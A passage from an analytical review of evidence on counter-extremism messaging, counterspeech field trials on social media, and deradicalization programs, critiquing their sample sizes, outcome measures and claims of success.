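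The campaign appears to have backfired on another question, since attitudes toward living in separated communities moved significantly in the wrong direction. Treacy and colleagues list a similar result for judging people by their appearance. When researchers ask many questions, a few answers will move in each direction by chance. Chance could therefore explain the harm as well as the success, although the adverse effect on attitudes toward separated communities was strong.

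*Countering Violent Extremism in Nigeria* (Marrone, Helmus and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial of *Ina Mafita*, a radio talk show broadcast in northern Nigeria, where Boko Haram recruits. The researchers recruited listeners by text message from a market research panel, assigned 2,064 people to listen each week to either the show or professional soccer matches, and surveyed them by text for about two months. Soccer was a sensible control because both groups had a program to follow and questions to answer.

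According to the key findings, the show strengthened listeners' belief in the importance of being a role model. Its effect on support for local committees that reintegrate at-risk youth was positive but not significant. It had no effect on views of kidnap victims, although it had tried to increase sympathy for them. Its effect on how much listeners valued diversity was zero or possibly negative, but the show never explicitly discussed diversity, so that result is weak evidence about its arguments.

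Marrone and colleagues also found larger effects among people who followed their assignment closely and among those who liked the story. The second comparison is misleading because people who like a show's story may have agreed with its message from the start. Comparing people who watched a video with people who didn't has the same problem. The sample was mostly male, urban and university-educated, so it probably didn't represent the people most likely to join Boko Haram.

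The Philippine trial was the least successful. RAND assigned 1,200 people on the island of Mindanao either to listen to a 48-episode radio drama about women's empowerment and good governance or to a control group. According to NSI, a research company that summarized a talk by three of the researchers, the proportions of men and women differed greatly between the groups, which revealed a bias in how people had been enrolled. A series of earthquakes then disrupted the data collection. The two groups' results were nearly the same, but this is weak evidence that the drama failed, because an existing difference between the groups could have canceled out its effect.

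### Controlled experiments, mostly with students

Outside live campaigns, researchers can ensure that people receive the message. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, 12 of them randomized. Each study compared a counter-narrative with a control among people exposed to a hostile story, usually about another group. The participants were mainly university and high school students, and most studies took place in North America.

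When Carthy and colleagues pooled every outcome, they found a small beneficial effect, which came from risk factors rather than violence. Some counter-narratives reduced hostility toward other groups, favoritism toward one's own, and "realistic" threat perceptions, such as the belief that another group endangers people's safety or jobs. They did not clearly reduce implicit bias or "symbolic" threat perceptions, such as the belief that a group endangers a way of life. Stories about people who defy a stereotype worked, as did inoculation, which prepares people to resist a message by having them argue against it. Straightforward persuasion had no significant effect.

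The same review gives three different verdicts on the intention to commit violence. The verdict is "no effect" in a heading of the plain-language summary, "inconclusive" in the text below it, and "sparse yet discouraging" in the abstract. "Inconclusive" fits the evidence best. Few students intend to commit political violence, so an experiment with a few hundred of them has almost no chance of detecting a reduction.

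Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek (2024) are similarly cautious in *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, which covers a series of reviews that five governments helped to commission, including the one by Carthy and colleagues. They write that so few good studies have measured violent intentions that the finding could still change. Good studies are also scarce outside messaging. A search for evaluations of police programs that build community ties found 2,273 candidates, only one of which was rigorous enough to include.

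Policymakers may see a simpler verdict from CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices. It rates counter-narratives "Effective" for reducing risk factors for violent radicalization. That wording is accurate, but a city official looking for a program could easily overlook "risk factors" and conclude that counter-narratives prevent radicalization, which nobody has shown. The site also lists persuasion as a type of counter-narrative, although Carthy and colleagues found no significant effect for it.

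Experiments with students do not fill the gap left by the live campaigns either. *Can appeals for peace promote tolerance and mitigate support for extremism*, which describes a survey experiment with adolescents in Burkina Faso, notes that researchers know little about whether such messages persuade at-risk young people in unstable places, who are the main recruits of extremist groups.

### How much the null results rule out

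Researchers often measure attitude change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The table gives the margin of error each trial could have achieved under favorable conditions. If a trial's estimate were zero, its 95% interval would extend this far on either side of zero.

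| Trial | Participants | Best-case margin (standard deviations) | What could widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ina Mafita*, Nigeria | 2,064 | ±0.09 | People who were assigned to the show but didn't listen |
| Social media posts, Indonesia | 1,570 | ±0.10 | People who dropped out between surveys |
| *Wuro Potal*, Burkina Faso | 2,904 | ±0.14 | People who missed sessions or dropped out |

The figures for Nigeria and Indonesia assume two equal groups. The figure for Burkina Faso assumes that the trial had the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size Bilali used to plan the sample. That trial had the most participants but also the widest margin, because it randomized whole villages. Neighbors tend to think alike, so sampling 22 of them provides less information than sampling 22 strangers.

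These margins are small enough that a null result from any of the three makes a large shift in the average attitude unlikely, at least for people who resemble the participants. If only half of the Nigerians assigned to the show had listened, the margin for the effect on listeners would double to about 0.17, which would still rule out a dramatic change.

However, the average attitude may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that 5% of a trial's participants sympathize with a violent group, and a campaign persuades a fifth of them to stop. Support would fall from 5% to 4%. A trial the size of the Indonesian one would detect this drop only about 16% of the time, so the result would probably be null even though the campaign had worked well on the people it most needed to persuade.

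With 1,570 sympathizers, the same success would be easy to detect, since support would fall from 100% to 80%. But to find that many, researchers would have to screen more than 31,000 people, and sympathizers have good reasons to lie to researchers. Most evaluators studied whoever was available, often people who already opposed extremist violence. An evaluation of radio programs made by Indonesian Islamic boarding schools also had this problem. Most of the schools were in peaceful areas, the students were not at particular risk, and some of them were not allowed to listen to the programs.

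Defenders of the campaigns can also argue that online messages are so cheap that even a tiny effect would justify them. Silverman and colleagues cite a Facebook campaign that reached more than 670,000 people for £2,500. If one in a thousand of them gave up their sympathy for a violent group, the campaign would have cost less than £4 for each person who did. A trial would need about 1.5 million participants to detect a fall in sympathy from 5% to 4.9%, so the existing trials with null results are far too small to rule out such an effect.

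The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to harm. If a campaign pushed one person in a thousand toward a violent group, the effect would be just as hard to detect and the campaign would cost just as little. The argument from low cost holds only if messages cannot do harm, and the adverse results in Indonesia and the signs of reactance are reasons to doubt that.

### How null results became successes

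Seven of the 30 reports that Treacy and colleagues reviewed concern one project, Breaking the ISIS Brand, which shows people videos of former ISIS members denouncing the group. In a 2020 report, Anne Speckhard, Molly Ellenberg and M. Ahmed describe showing one of the videos to two focus groups of Somali Americans, who filled in questionnaires before and after. Their answers did not change significantly. The researchers nevertheless present the video as effective at protecting people against recruitment.

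The argument seems to rest on what participants thought after the video. None found terrorist groups appealing, they viewed ISIS negatively, and they considered the defector authentic, though some doubted his remorse. But their answers had barely changed, so they must have held much the same views of ISIS beforehand. Treacy and colleagues also could not see why the report described the participants as "at-risk".

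This null result is almost no evidence for or against the video's effectiveness. Even if the two focus groups had 20 members between them, the questionnaires could reliably have detected only a change of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which would be very large for a single short video. Participants who already rejected ISIS also had little room to improve. A fair conclusion would have been that the participants found the speaker credible and that the study could not measure an effect on their attitudes.

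Other reports from the project follow a similar pattern. In an earlier set of focus groups, the evaluators gave participants no questionnaire beforehand, but concluded that they might have become deradicalized or "even further turned away from ISIS". In a Facebook campaign aimed at profiles that seemed vulnerable to recruitment, people watched for an average of 10.5 seconds, pro-ISIS comments dominated in some areas, and nobody contacted the campaign. The evaluators judged it effective because it engaged the target audience better than the general population. Many campaigns miss their audience, so reaching ISIS supporters is a real success in targeting, but the comments give no reason to think that the supporters changed their minds.

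Independent researchers sometimes overstate results too. NSI's summary of the RAND talk describes two trials with mixed results and one that had largely broken down, then concludes that the studies "imply that counter-messaging campaigns can be effective". It also exaggerates in the other direction, reporting a "boomerang effect" in Nigeria on sympathy for kidnap victims where the published key findings report no effect. Treacy and colleagues refer at one point to "evidence of their overall positive impact", even though they scored 21 of 30 reports low and elsewhere urge caution about the same results.

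The claim that a video protects people is testable, and protection is a reasonable aim for an audience that already rejects extremism. Researchers could show the video to a random half of the participants, expose everyone to a recruiting argument some weeks later, and compare the two halves' responses. The experiments that Carthy and colleagues reviewed already pair a counter-narrative with the story it opposes. The video would count as a success if viewers' attitudes stayed the same while the other half became more sympathetic to the recruiters.

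## What happens when social media users are assigned to messages at random?

Social media platforms record what people post, so a trial on a platform can measure behavior without asking anyone a question. Participants usually don't know they are in a study, so they aren't tempted to give the answers researchers want. In the largest trial of this kind, celebrity videos reduced hateful posts on X in Nigeria by 2.5%, but the participants may simply have posted less of everything. Smaller trials of direct replies to hateful users have had mixed results, and in one, public replies seem to have hurt the people they defended.

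### Celebrity videos in Nigeria

In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) began with 1.7 billion public posts from Nigerian accounts. A language model trained on Nigerian posts scored each post for hate from 0 to 1. Users qualified for the trial if they had posted, reposted or liked at least two high-scoring posts about a Nigerian ethnic group. The researchers checked 50 of these users by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.

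The final sample was 73,136 people. The median participant posted 133 times a month, and less than one of those posts was hateful. Most participants were therefore ordinary users who sometimes spread ethnic hate, unlike the ISIS sympathizers whom many earlier campaigns targeted. The researchers removed the users who mentioned others, or were mentioned, most often, so the trial doesn't measure how the video affects the best-connected accounts.

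People who talk to each other online may pass on a message's effects. To limit this spillover, Jahani and colleagues grouped participants into 4,253 clusters of accounts that often mentioned or reposted one another, and randomly assigned whole clusters to treatment or control. They then gave each person an 18% chance of switching to the opposite group. The switching put some people in a different group from most of their contacts, so the researchers could also look for spillover within clusters.

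For 140 days, from November 2023 to April 2024, the treatment group could receive a 42-second video ad in which seven singers, actors and comedians from different ethnic groups asked Nigerians to "stop posting hate to other ethnic groups". X's advertising system determined who received it, and delivered it to 17,650 people, or 45.8% of the treatment group. X showed them the ad about 52 times each on average. Whenever someone liked or reposted the ad, the researchers withdrew it and posted it again to keep it from spreading to the control group.

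Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.9%). This is the intent-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the 45.8% who received the ad gives a 5.5% fall among those reached. Reposts of hateful content fell by 2.6% and original hateful posts by 1.3%.

These are small changes. The average participant made 3.9 hateful posts a month, so a 2.5% fall is about one fewer every ten months. But the campaign was cheap. It cost about $7,500 a month, which on the same figures is roughly $2 for each hateful post avoided. Jahani and colleagues estimate that it cost 71% less than ordinary moderation for each percentage point of hate removed. That comparison is very rough, because it relies on a guess at X's moderation budget in Nigeria and on a 5% removal rate that a whistleblower reported for Facebook in 2021.

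### Less hate or less posting?

The treatment group's total posting fell by 4.6%, more than its hateful posting did. The difference was not significant, so the trial provides no evidence that hate became a smaller share of what people posted. Total posting also fell more than hateful posting in every subgroup. The intervals below are based on the published standard errors.

| Participants | Change in hateful posts | 95% interval | Change in all posts |
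|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −2.5% | −4.9% to −0.2% | −4.6% |
| Below-median share of hate | −3.2% | −5.9% to −0.6% | −6.6% |
| Above-median share of hate | −1.9% | −5.4% to +1.6% | −2.8% |
| Below-median activity | −0.8% | −3.3% to +1.6% | −2.2% |
| Above-median activity | −4.3% | −7.9% to −0.6% | −7.2% |

The gap between the percentage changes in hateful posts and all posts may come from how Jahani and colleagues calculated them. They added one to each user's count and took the logarithm, a common way to keep users with a count of zero in the analysis. Adding one barely affects the percentage change in a total of 133 posts a month, but it roughly halves the change in a count of 0.86, the median number of hateful posts. If the median participant posted 4.6% less of everything, the calculated fall in hateful posts would be only about 2.1%. The trial found a fall of 2.5%, so a general drop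 in posting could explain nearly all of the effect on hateful posts.

People might post less because the video made them reconsider joining an argument, or because they grew tired of an ad that X showed them 52 times. A fall in hateful posts is welcome to the targets of ethnic hate either way, but only the first explanation involves persuasion. To help distinguish these explanations, Jahani and colleagues could have shown the control group an ad for something unrelated, with the same celebrities and equally often. They could also count posts about a harmless subject, such as soccer. If those fell as much as the hateful posts, the video probably had no specific effect on hateful posting.

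Jahani and colleagues conclude that the campaign worked better on people who were more active and less hateful, but the table only weakly supports this. The effect was not significant among participants with an above-median share of hate, but the estimates for the two halves differ by only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. Original hateful posts fell more in the more hateful half (2.0%) than in the less hateful one (0.7%), though neither fall was significant. The median share of hate was only 0.5%, so the "more hateful" half includes anyone with more than one hateful post in 200. We can therefore learn very little from the trial about committed propagandists.

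The finding that about 75% of the reduction lasted for another four months is weaker still. Jahani and colleagues plot the obvious test, a comparison of the two groups' hateful posts from May to August 2024, but they calculated the 75% without using the random assignment. They took all the participants, treated or not, and estimated how much of each person's change in hateful posting during the campaign remained afterward. People's posting habits change for many reasons, such as a new job or a lost interest in politics, and those changes often last, so the calculation could have produced a similar figure even if the video had done nothing.

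Applying the 75% to the campaign assumes that a change caused by an ad lasts as long as a change caused by anything else. Hause Lin and colleagues introduced the method in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) and found in simulations that it recovers the right answer. Its accuracy in a real trial depends on that assumption, including when researchers use it to estimate how long AI persuasion lasts.

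In the last two months before the campaign, when the video could not yet have had any effect, the treatment group already seemed to post slightly less hate than the control group. Jahani and colleagues suspect that people deleted some of their recent posts after seeing the video. This is plausible, since the researchers would not find posts that had already been deleted, but the two groups might also have diverged by chance. When the researchers extended their baseline into September 2023, the estimated effect shrank to 2.1% and narrowly lost statistical significance.

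### The claim that hateful reposts fell by half

The trial's most striking result concerns people who never received the ad. Jahani and colleagues report that reaching a large share of a hateful account's audience cut reposts of its hateful content by more than 50%. They got this figure by scaling up a much smaller estimated effect, and did not observe a fall of that size directly.

The researchers first looked for spillover among the participants and found none, but their test was unlikely to detect any. Only about 3% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants. From one month to the next, participants also replaced 78% of the accounts they reposted, so the treated users had few lasting contacts to influence.

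The researchers then chose 400 "upstream" accounts outside the trial whose hateful posts participants had often reposted. Before the campaign, participants had supplied at least 37% of each account's reposts. Random assignment gave some of these accounts a larger share of treated users in their audience than others. For each additional percentage point of treated audience, hateful reposts fell by 2.9% among participants, which was significant, and by 2.1% among everyone else, which was not.

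A rough calculation comes close to the 53% fall in hateful reposts that Jahani and colleagues report for the average upstream account. If participants supplied 37% of an account's reposts and half of them were in the treatment group, treated users made up about 18.5% of its audience. If each of those percentage points reduced hateful reposts by 2.9%, the total fall would be about 54%. But the interval for the effect per point runs from 0.5% to 5.4%, so the same calculation can give anything from a 10% fall to no hateful reposts at all. It also assumes that each point has the same effect, even as the number of treated followers approaches zero.

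The result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the trial. Treated participants cut their hateful reposts by only 2.6%. If they supplied 18.5% of an account's reposts, this cut would directly remove about 0.5% of the total, so something would have to multiply that effect about a hundredfold to produce the result. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system showed the accounts' posts to fewer people because engagement had dropped, but they could not inspect the system. They found no sign of the simpler explanation, that non-participants missed the posts because participants had stopped sharing them.

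Some spillover may still be real. The researchers registered this analysis in advance, and when they repeated it on the months before the campaign, they found no effect, as they should have. But when they changed their measure of the audience to give more weight to reposts of the most hateful content, the effect per point fell from 2.9% to 0.9% and was no longer significant. I think the 53% justifies another trial, but I would not use it to predict what a larger campaign could achieve.

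### Facebook's test on people engaging with extremist content

Facebook ran a randomized test on users much closer to violent extremism, who had engaged with content sympathetic to Islamist terrorist movements. *Counterspeech*, a research review by Buerger (2024), describes how Facebook showed some of these users pop-up ads with counterspeech. Some ads opposed extremist messages directly, and others offered an alternative. Saltman and colleagues, who also studied the search module discussed earlier, compared how often the treatment and control groups broke Facebook's rules over the next 90 days.

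The ads had no noticeable effect on the wider audience. Among users who had viewed, shared or otherwise engaged with violent extremist content more heavily, some later sought out less of it. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, add that the test showed no sign of backfire, such as increased radicalization.

An effect limited to the highest-risk users is what campaigners would want, and it is plausible, because users on the edge of the audience probably broke the rules so rarely that there were few violations to prevent. But subgroups can also differ by chance, especially when the overall result is null. In the experiment with American Muslims discussed earlier, counter-narratives instead increased support for ISIS among people at greater risk. One of these findings may be wrong, or the two experiments may have reached very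 different kinds of high-risk people.

Rule violations are a useful outcome because they are behavior that Facebook could measure without a survey. But Facebook could count only the violations it caught, so a user who had learned to avoid detection would look the same as one who had lost interest in extremism. Because Facebook's own staff ran the test, they had data that outsiders could not get, but outside researchers can't easily repeat it.

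### Replies to hateful users

Counterspeakers often reply in public to hateful posts. Researchers can test these replies without a platform's help by choosing at random which users get one. In an experiment published in 2017, Kevin Munger used Twitter bots to rebuke accounts that had used anti-black slurs. The bots appeared to be black or white and had many followers or few. According to Buerger, white men were more likely to change their behavior after a rebuke from a white bot with many followers than after one from a black bot or a white bot with few followers. If that is right, a message that fails from one sender may work from another, so a campaign's null result may partly reflect who delivered the message.

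In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages. They randomly assigned each user to a control group or to receive a reply that appealed to empathy, used humor, or warned of consequences. Over four weeks, users who received the empathetic reply posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average than the control group, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Humor and warnings had no consistent effect.

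The deletions make it more believable that users in Nigeria deleted posts too. The experiment also raises the same doubt about whether users simply tweeted less overall. Those who received the empathetic reply sent 91.6 fewer tweets of all kinds, and only about one in 70 of the missing tweets was xenophobic. If about the same share of their tweets was xenophobic to begin with, they just used Twitter less. With roughly 340 people in each group, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is also near the limit of what the experiment could detect. The deletion result is more convincing, because the effect was twice as large and people who had lost interest in Twitter would have had no reason to delete a tweet.

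Automated replies could make counterspeech much cheaper. Buerger describes a Reddit bot that posted 454 prewritten replies to personal attacks. In the following 60 days, personal attacks made up a smaller share of comments by the users it had replied to. This share is a better measure than the number of attacks, which can fall just because someone comments less. However, the control group came from other parts of Reddit, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

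Language models can now write a new reply to each post. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 such replies under Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. Among tweets with at least ten views, the replies reduced user engagement by more than 20%. This result describes the audience's behavior and doesn't show that the people who posted the tweets became less hateful. If a reply affects how many people see a tweet, the ten-view cutoff could also make the tweets that received a generated reply less comparable to those that didn't.

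In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel randomly assigned 2,664 hateful users on X to a generic reply, a reply that a language model had tailored to their post, or no reply, and then measured the users' behavior. Generic warnings about consequences reduced hate speech. The tailored replies did not, and may have increased it. This counts against expecting a message to persuade better because an AI system has adapted it to the recipient. The finding on warnings is the reverse of what Hangartner and colleagues found, so it isn't clear that any one style of reply works reliably.

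Most of these experiments measured effects on the person who posted the hate, but many counterspeakers say they are mainly trying to reach bystanders. In an online experiment that Buerger describes, 180 people read versions of a discussion and added their own comments. Their comments were less hostile when the researchers had removed the extreme hate from the thread. Adding counterspeech had no significant effect, but with about 45 people per version, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

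### Harassment under an authoritarian government

Ferrali and Larreguy (2024), in *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, studied both victims and harassers. They worked with a charity in a country they left unnamed to protect the charity from reprisals. The charity identified Twitter users who harassed opposition activists and other government critics, then randomly assigned pairs of harassers and victims to one of three conditions. In the public condition, it reported the abusive post to Twitter and replied with a message of support for the victim. In the private condition, it also reported the post but sent the support as a direct message. It took no action for pairs in the control group.

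Over nearly seven weeks, the harassers sent their victims about as many posts as before, in equally toxic language. Twitter decided that the reported posts were not harassment, and every harasser's account stayed active. Many of these accounts had few followers and no identifiable owner. Ferrali and Larreguy think that government agents may have run some of them, and people who are paid to harass others are unlikely to respond to an appeal to conscience.

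The public replies appear to have harmed the victims. Their followers engaged with them 0.06 standard deviations less overall, with 25% fewer likes and 26% fewer replies. The victims also posted somewhat less, but that result was not statistically significant. Ferrali and Larreguy think the replies drew attention to the harassment and frightened followers, who could become targets themselves. As evidence, they note that the victims' posting dropped mainly in the first weeks, while their followers' engagement stayed low. Nobody asked the followers why they engaged less, so fear remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

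Victims who received private support posted 0.09 standard deviations more and gained 1.5% more followers. Ferrali and Larreguy present these increases as findings in the paper's abstract, but neither was statistically significant by the usual standard, even with their lenient one-sided test. The private group had only 97 victims. The evidence for a difference between public and private support is somewhat stronger than the evidence for either effect alone.

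The researchers found no effect on the harassers, and they detected the harm only because they also measured the people the messages were meant to help. Jahani and colleagues did not measure the effects on members of the ethnic groups targeted in Nigeria.

### The limits of posting logs

Random assignment removed the worst problem in evaluations of earlier campaigns, which compared viewers with non-viewers. In Nigeria, heavy users were the most exposed to the ad, so that comparison would have mixed up the effect of the video with their habits. News events and changes to X's rules affected both randomly assigned groups, so they can't easily explain the difference.

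Randomization does less to address errors in measuring the outcome. If a classifier mislabels posts equally often in both groups, the errors mostly make a difference between the groups harder to detect. Errors that the campaign causes are more serious. Treated users in Nigeria mentioned the celebrities alongside words such as "hate" and "violence" slightly more often than control users did. A classifier could mistake someone repeating the campaign's plea for someone spreading hate, which would hide part of a real effect. Other users might switch to coded insults that the classifier misses, which would make it look as if the campaign had reduced hate when it hadn't.

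Jahani and colleagues tried stricter and looser definitions of hate, as well as lists of hateful words, and the estimated fall stayed between 1.8% and 2.7%. Their result therefore probably doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. These checks would not detect a switch to new coded language, because the word lists came from older posts. To look for such a switch, people could read a random sample of posts from both groups without knowing which group each user belonged to.

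Accounts that disappear cause another problem. During the Nigerian trial and its follow-up, 4,649 participants deactivated their accounts, made them private or had them suspended. It is reassuring that the rate was almost the same in both groups, but the kinds of people who disappeared could still have differed. For example, the video might have driven away some annoyed users, while X suspended more of the hateful users in the control group. Because the effect is only 2.5%, even a modest imbalance could matter. Suspensions could also distort Facebook's test, because a suspended user can't keep breaking the rules and so may look reformed.

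None of these trials followed people off the platform. Nigerians who post less hate on X may post more of it in private WhatsApp groups, or say it aloud. RAND's Nigerian radio trial, by contrast, surveyed listeners' attitudes but did not observe their behavior. A survey of random samples from both groups on X would have shown whether attitudes toward other ethnic groups had changed along with the posts.

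The video's effect on ethnic violence would be much harder to measure. Treated and control users could live on the same street, so researchers can't use local crime records to tell whether the video made anyone safer. They could randomize by city and compare violence between cities, but any change in violence from a 2.5% fall in hateful posts would probably be far too small to detect in those records.

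## What do deradicalization programs show about measuring individual change?

Posting logs cover thousands of people but reveal little about each one. Staff in deradicalization programs may know a participant for months or years, but the programs work with few people and rarely have a comparison group. They usually judge success by what participants say and how staff interpret it, and both participants and staff have reasons to report progress.

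### How the programs work

Unlike a mass campaign, which sends everyone the same message, a deradicalization program tries to fit its help to the person. One participant may talk to a mentor who once belonged to a similar group, another may discuss ideology with a religious scholar, and a third may mainly need somewhere to live. In *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, Maiberg (2026) writes that programs usually aim to help participants make friends outside the movement, build an identity that doesn't depend on it, question its ideology, meet their needs without violence and improve their mental health.

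Many deradicalization programs use case management. Staff assess the participant, draw up a plan, provide help, check progress and close the case. They often share information and decisions with police, social workers and health services. Tailoring the help to each person is sensible, but it complicates evaluation, because if one person receives therapy and another receives housing, an average effect may describe neither of them.

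Programs also disagree about what they are trying to change. Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025), in *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, write that these programs aim to get people to leave violent groups or stop violent behavior, and only sometimes to give up an extremist identity. If a man leaves a neo-Nazi gang but keeps his views, one program would count him as a success while another would consider its work with him unfinished. *Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation*, Valdebenito and Eisner's (2025) plan for a meta-analysis, counts either kind of change as success, along with preventing radicalization.

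### Counter Conversations

The best-documented online version is the Counter Conversations pilot, which ISD ran with Facebook funding. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes how ISD began with public Facebook pages that attracted supporters of extreme-right or Islamist movements. Software flagged people whose comments used violent or dehumanizing language. Staff then searched a sample of public profiles for further signs, such as extremist images or friends in extremist networks, and rated how much risk each person posed.

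Ten "intervention providers", who were former extremists, survivors of extremist attacks and professional counselors, wrote to the selected people through Facebook Messenger. If someone ignored two messages, the provider stopped writing to them.

| Stage | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the chosen pages | Over 42,000 | |
| Flagged by software | About 7,000 | |
| Reviewed by staff | 1,600 | |
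| Selected for outreach | 814 | |
| Contacted | 569 | 100% |
| Replied | 112 | 19.7% |
| Exchanged five or more messages | 76 | 13.4% |
| Showed signs of possible impact | 8 | 1.4% |

ISD counted a conversation as having a possible impact if the person suggested that it had changed their mind, admitted that their posts might harm others, or asked to continue by phone or in person. Davey and colleagues report that one in ten sustained conversations showed such a sign, which is correct but excludes the 493 people who never had a sustained conversation. They also report that two in five of those who suggested they had changed their minds stopped posting extremist content on their Facebook walls. Only eight people showed any sign of impact, so this is at most three people.

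Davey and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. An apology may be insincere, and someone who stops posting in public may carry on in private. They also accept that outreach could harden a person's views. Some people replied aggressively or blocked the provider, and the pilot couldn't show whether they became more extreme.

ISD selected 245 people whom it never contacted because the providers ran out of time. If it had chosen by lottery whom to contact, the uncontacted people could have served as a control group, and ISD could have compared the two groups' later public posts. If a fifth of the uncontacted people had stopped posting extremist content anyway, a comparison of groups this size could have reliably detected only differences of about nine percentage points or more. That is far too coarse to confirm eight successes, but it might have shown whether messages from strangers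 were making many people worse.

The pilot's comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret. Islamists replied more often than right-wing extremists (26% against 16%), but this may reflect their age rather than greater openness to persuasion. Among the Islamists, 77% appeared to be under 30, while 72% of the right-wing extremists were over 45, and people under 30 were more than four times as likely to reply as people over 60. Facebook put messages from strangers in a secondary inbox, and Davey and colleagues suspect that many older users didn't know it existed.

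The provider who replied fastest also had the longest conversation, with more than 500 exchanges, and Davey and colleagues recommend quick replies partly on that basis. This matters for AI persuasion because a chatbot always replies at once. However, the fastest provider may have been the best at talking to people, and ISD let providers choose their own tone and topics. ISD would have had to vary the delay at random to separate the effect of speed from that of skill. Davey and colleagues also found that every conversation with signs of impact dealt explicitly with extremism. This is partly a result of how impact was measured, since people are unlikely to say they have changed their minds about extremism if nobody has brought it up.

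Most of the people contacted did not know they were in a program. Providers had to explain why they were writing if someone asked, and seven people did. Six of them ended the conversation, sometimes after an angry reply, and the seventh continued but became aggressive. The secrecy helps measurement in one way, because people who don't know they are being assessed have less reason to fake progress. But a better study would normally need participants' consent, and asking for it might drive away most of the people researchers want to study.

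### What reviewers found offline

The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs, has looked for stronger evidence offline. For *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) searched in seven languages for studies published since 2000. They accepted only experiments and stronger non-randomized comparisons as evidence of effectiveness, and found no studies that qualified. The 47 studies they included cover how staff carry out the work, so they can show that a program runs as planned but not that it changes participants.

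Most deradicalization programs operate in prisons, according to *Psychosocial processes and intervention strategies behind islamist deradicalisation*, the plan for another review, but research covers prisons no better. Neyroud and colleagues describe a survey of criminal justice research that began with nearly 70,000 records and ended with 67 eligible studies. It found very little on prisons and nothing on supervision in the community. Few of the 67 studies measured extremism or radicalization.

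In 2016 Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans used a comparison group to evaluate a Muslim-led community program in the United States. The program brought together a wide range of local groups, taught residents about public safety and connected vulnerable people with professional help. Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues (2020) accepted only this evaluation in *Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness for reducing violent extremism*, the search of police programs mentioned earlier, although they would have counted changes in attitudes and beliefs as well as behavior. A second Campbell review, on partnerships between police and other agencies, found no other study of effects on radicalization, so both reviews rest on the same study.

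Williams and colleagues compared participants with people outside the program, using survey questions about attitudes and social life. Participants did better on several measures of deradicalization, with effects the reviewers call small to medium, but worse on one item, "I make friends with people from other races". Neyroud and colleagues call the program "promising", which seems fair. But nobody has tested whether the differences lasted, and all of them rely on participants' self-reports. Because the program served a community, the result also provides little evidence about convicted terrorists or committed members of violent groups.

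Outside evaluators can reach very different conclusions from a program's own staff. According to a report in *The Times* cited by Braddock, 33 British programs had reported success rates of 90% or more, but a 2018 evaluation by the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests public policies, found that 31 of them had no effect or were counterproductive. Small programs can show no measurable effect even when they help, so the finding is more useful as a warning about self-reported success than as an estimate of how many programs fail.

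Routine measurement has been slow to improve. For *Development and Pilot Test of the RAND Program Evaluation Toolkit* (Beaghley, Helmus and colleagues, 2017), RAND interviewed the managers of 30 programs, most of them American. Few programs collected long-term outcomes, and almost no managers could describe any analysis of their short-term data. Managers blamed a lack of money and confusion about how to evaluate. A terrorism scholar once told Maiberg that people who claim success "either lie or simply do not know what they are talking about". Maiberg reported in November 2026 that only about half of practitioners assess participants' progress with standard tools or criteria set in advance.

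### Why apparent progress can mislead

Many programs work only with volunteers, as do all 12 providers Maiberg interviewed. People who agree to meet a counselor may already be thinking of leaving their movement, so they would probably do better than people who refuse, even if the counseling achieved nothing. Compulsory programs partly avoid this problem, but people who are ordered to attend may not really participate. Lewis and colleagues found 11 studies that compared or discussed the two approaches, and the benefits of either remain unclear.

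According to Davey and colleagues, the British government reported that over 300 people had completed its Channel program with reduced vulnerability, but didn't say how it measured this. Even with a good measure, the figure would mean little without the number of people who started, because someone who is becoming more extreme is likely to drop out and not be counted.

Reoffending seems a more objective outcome because it doesn't depend on what a participant says, but most people convicted of terrorism offenses never face another such conviction, with or without treatment. Suppose 200 prisoners complete a program and six of them, or 3%, commit another terrorism offense within five years. The prison could truthfully report that 97% did not. If 4% of similar prisoners reoffend without the program, it has prevented two people from reoffending, but if only 2% do, it has increased reoffending.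 Lewis and colleagues list the lack of such base rates among the main obstacles to evaluation, and even with good ones, a study would need thousands of prisoners to detect a difference this small.

Reoffending figures also depend on how closely people are monitored. Police may watch program participants more closely than other former prisoners and so catch more of their offenses, which can make a program look harmful. Offenses can also be missed, because staff have trouble following people after they leave. *Psychosocial processes and intervention strategies behind islamist deradicalisation* describes follow-up as usually insufficient or absent. A person who moves abroad and joins an armed group there could therefore count as a success. A clean record is also at best evidence of disengagement, not of deradicalization.

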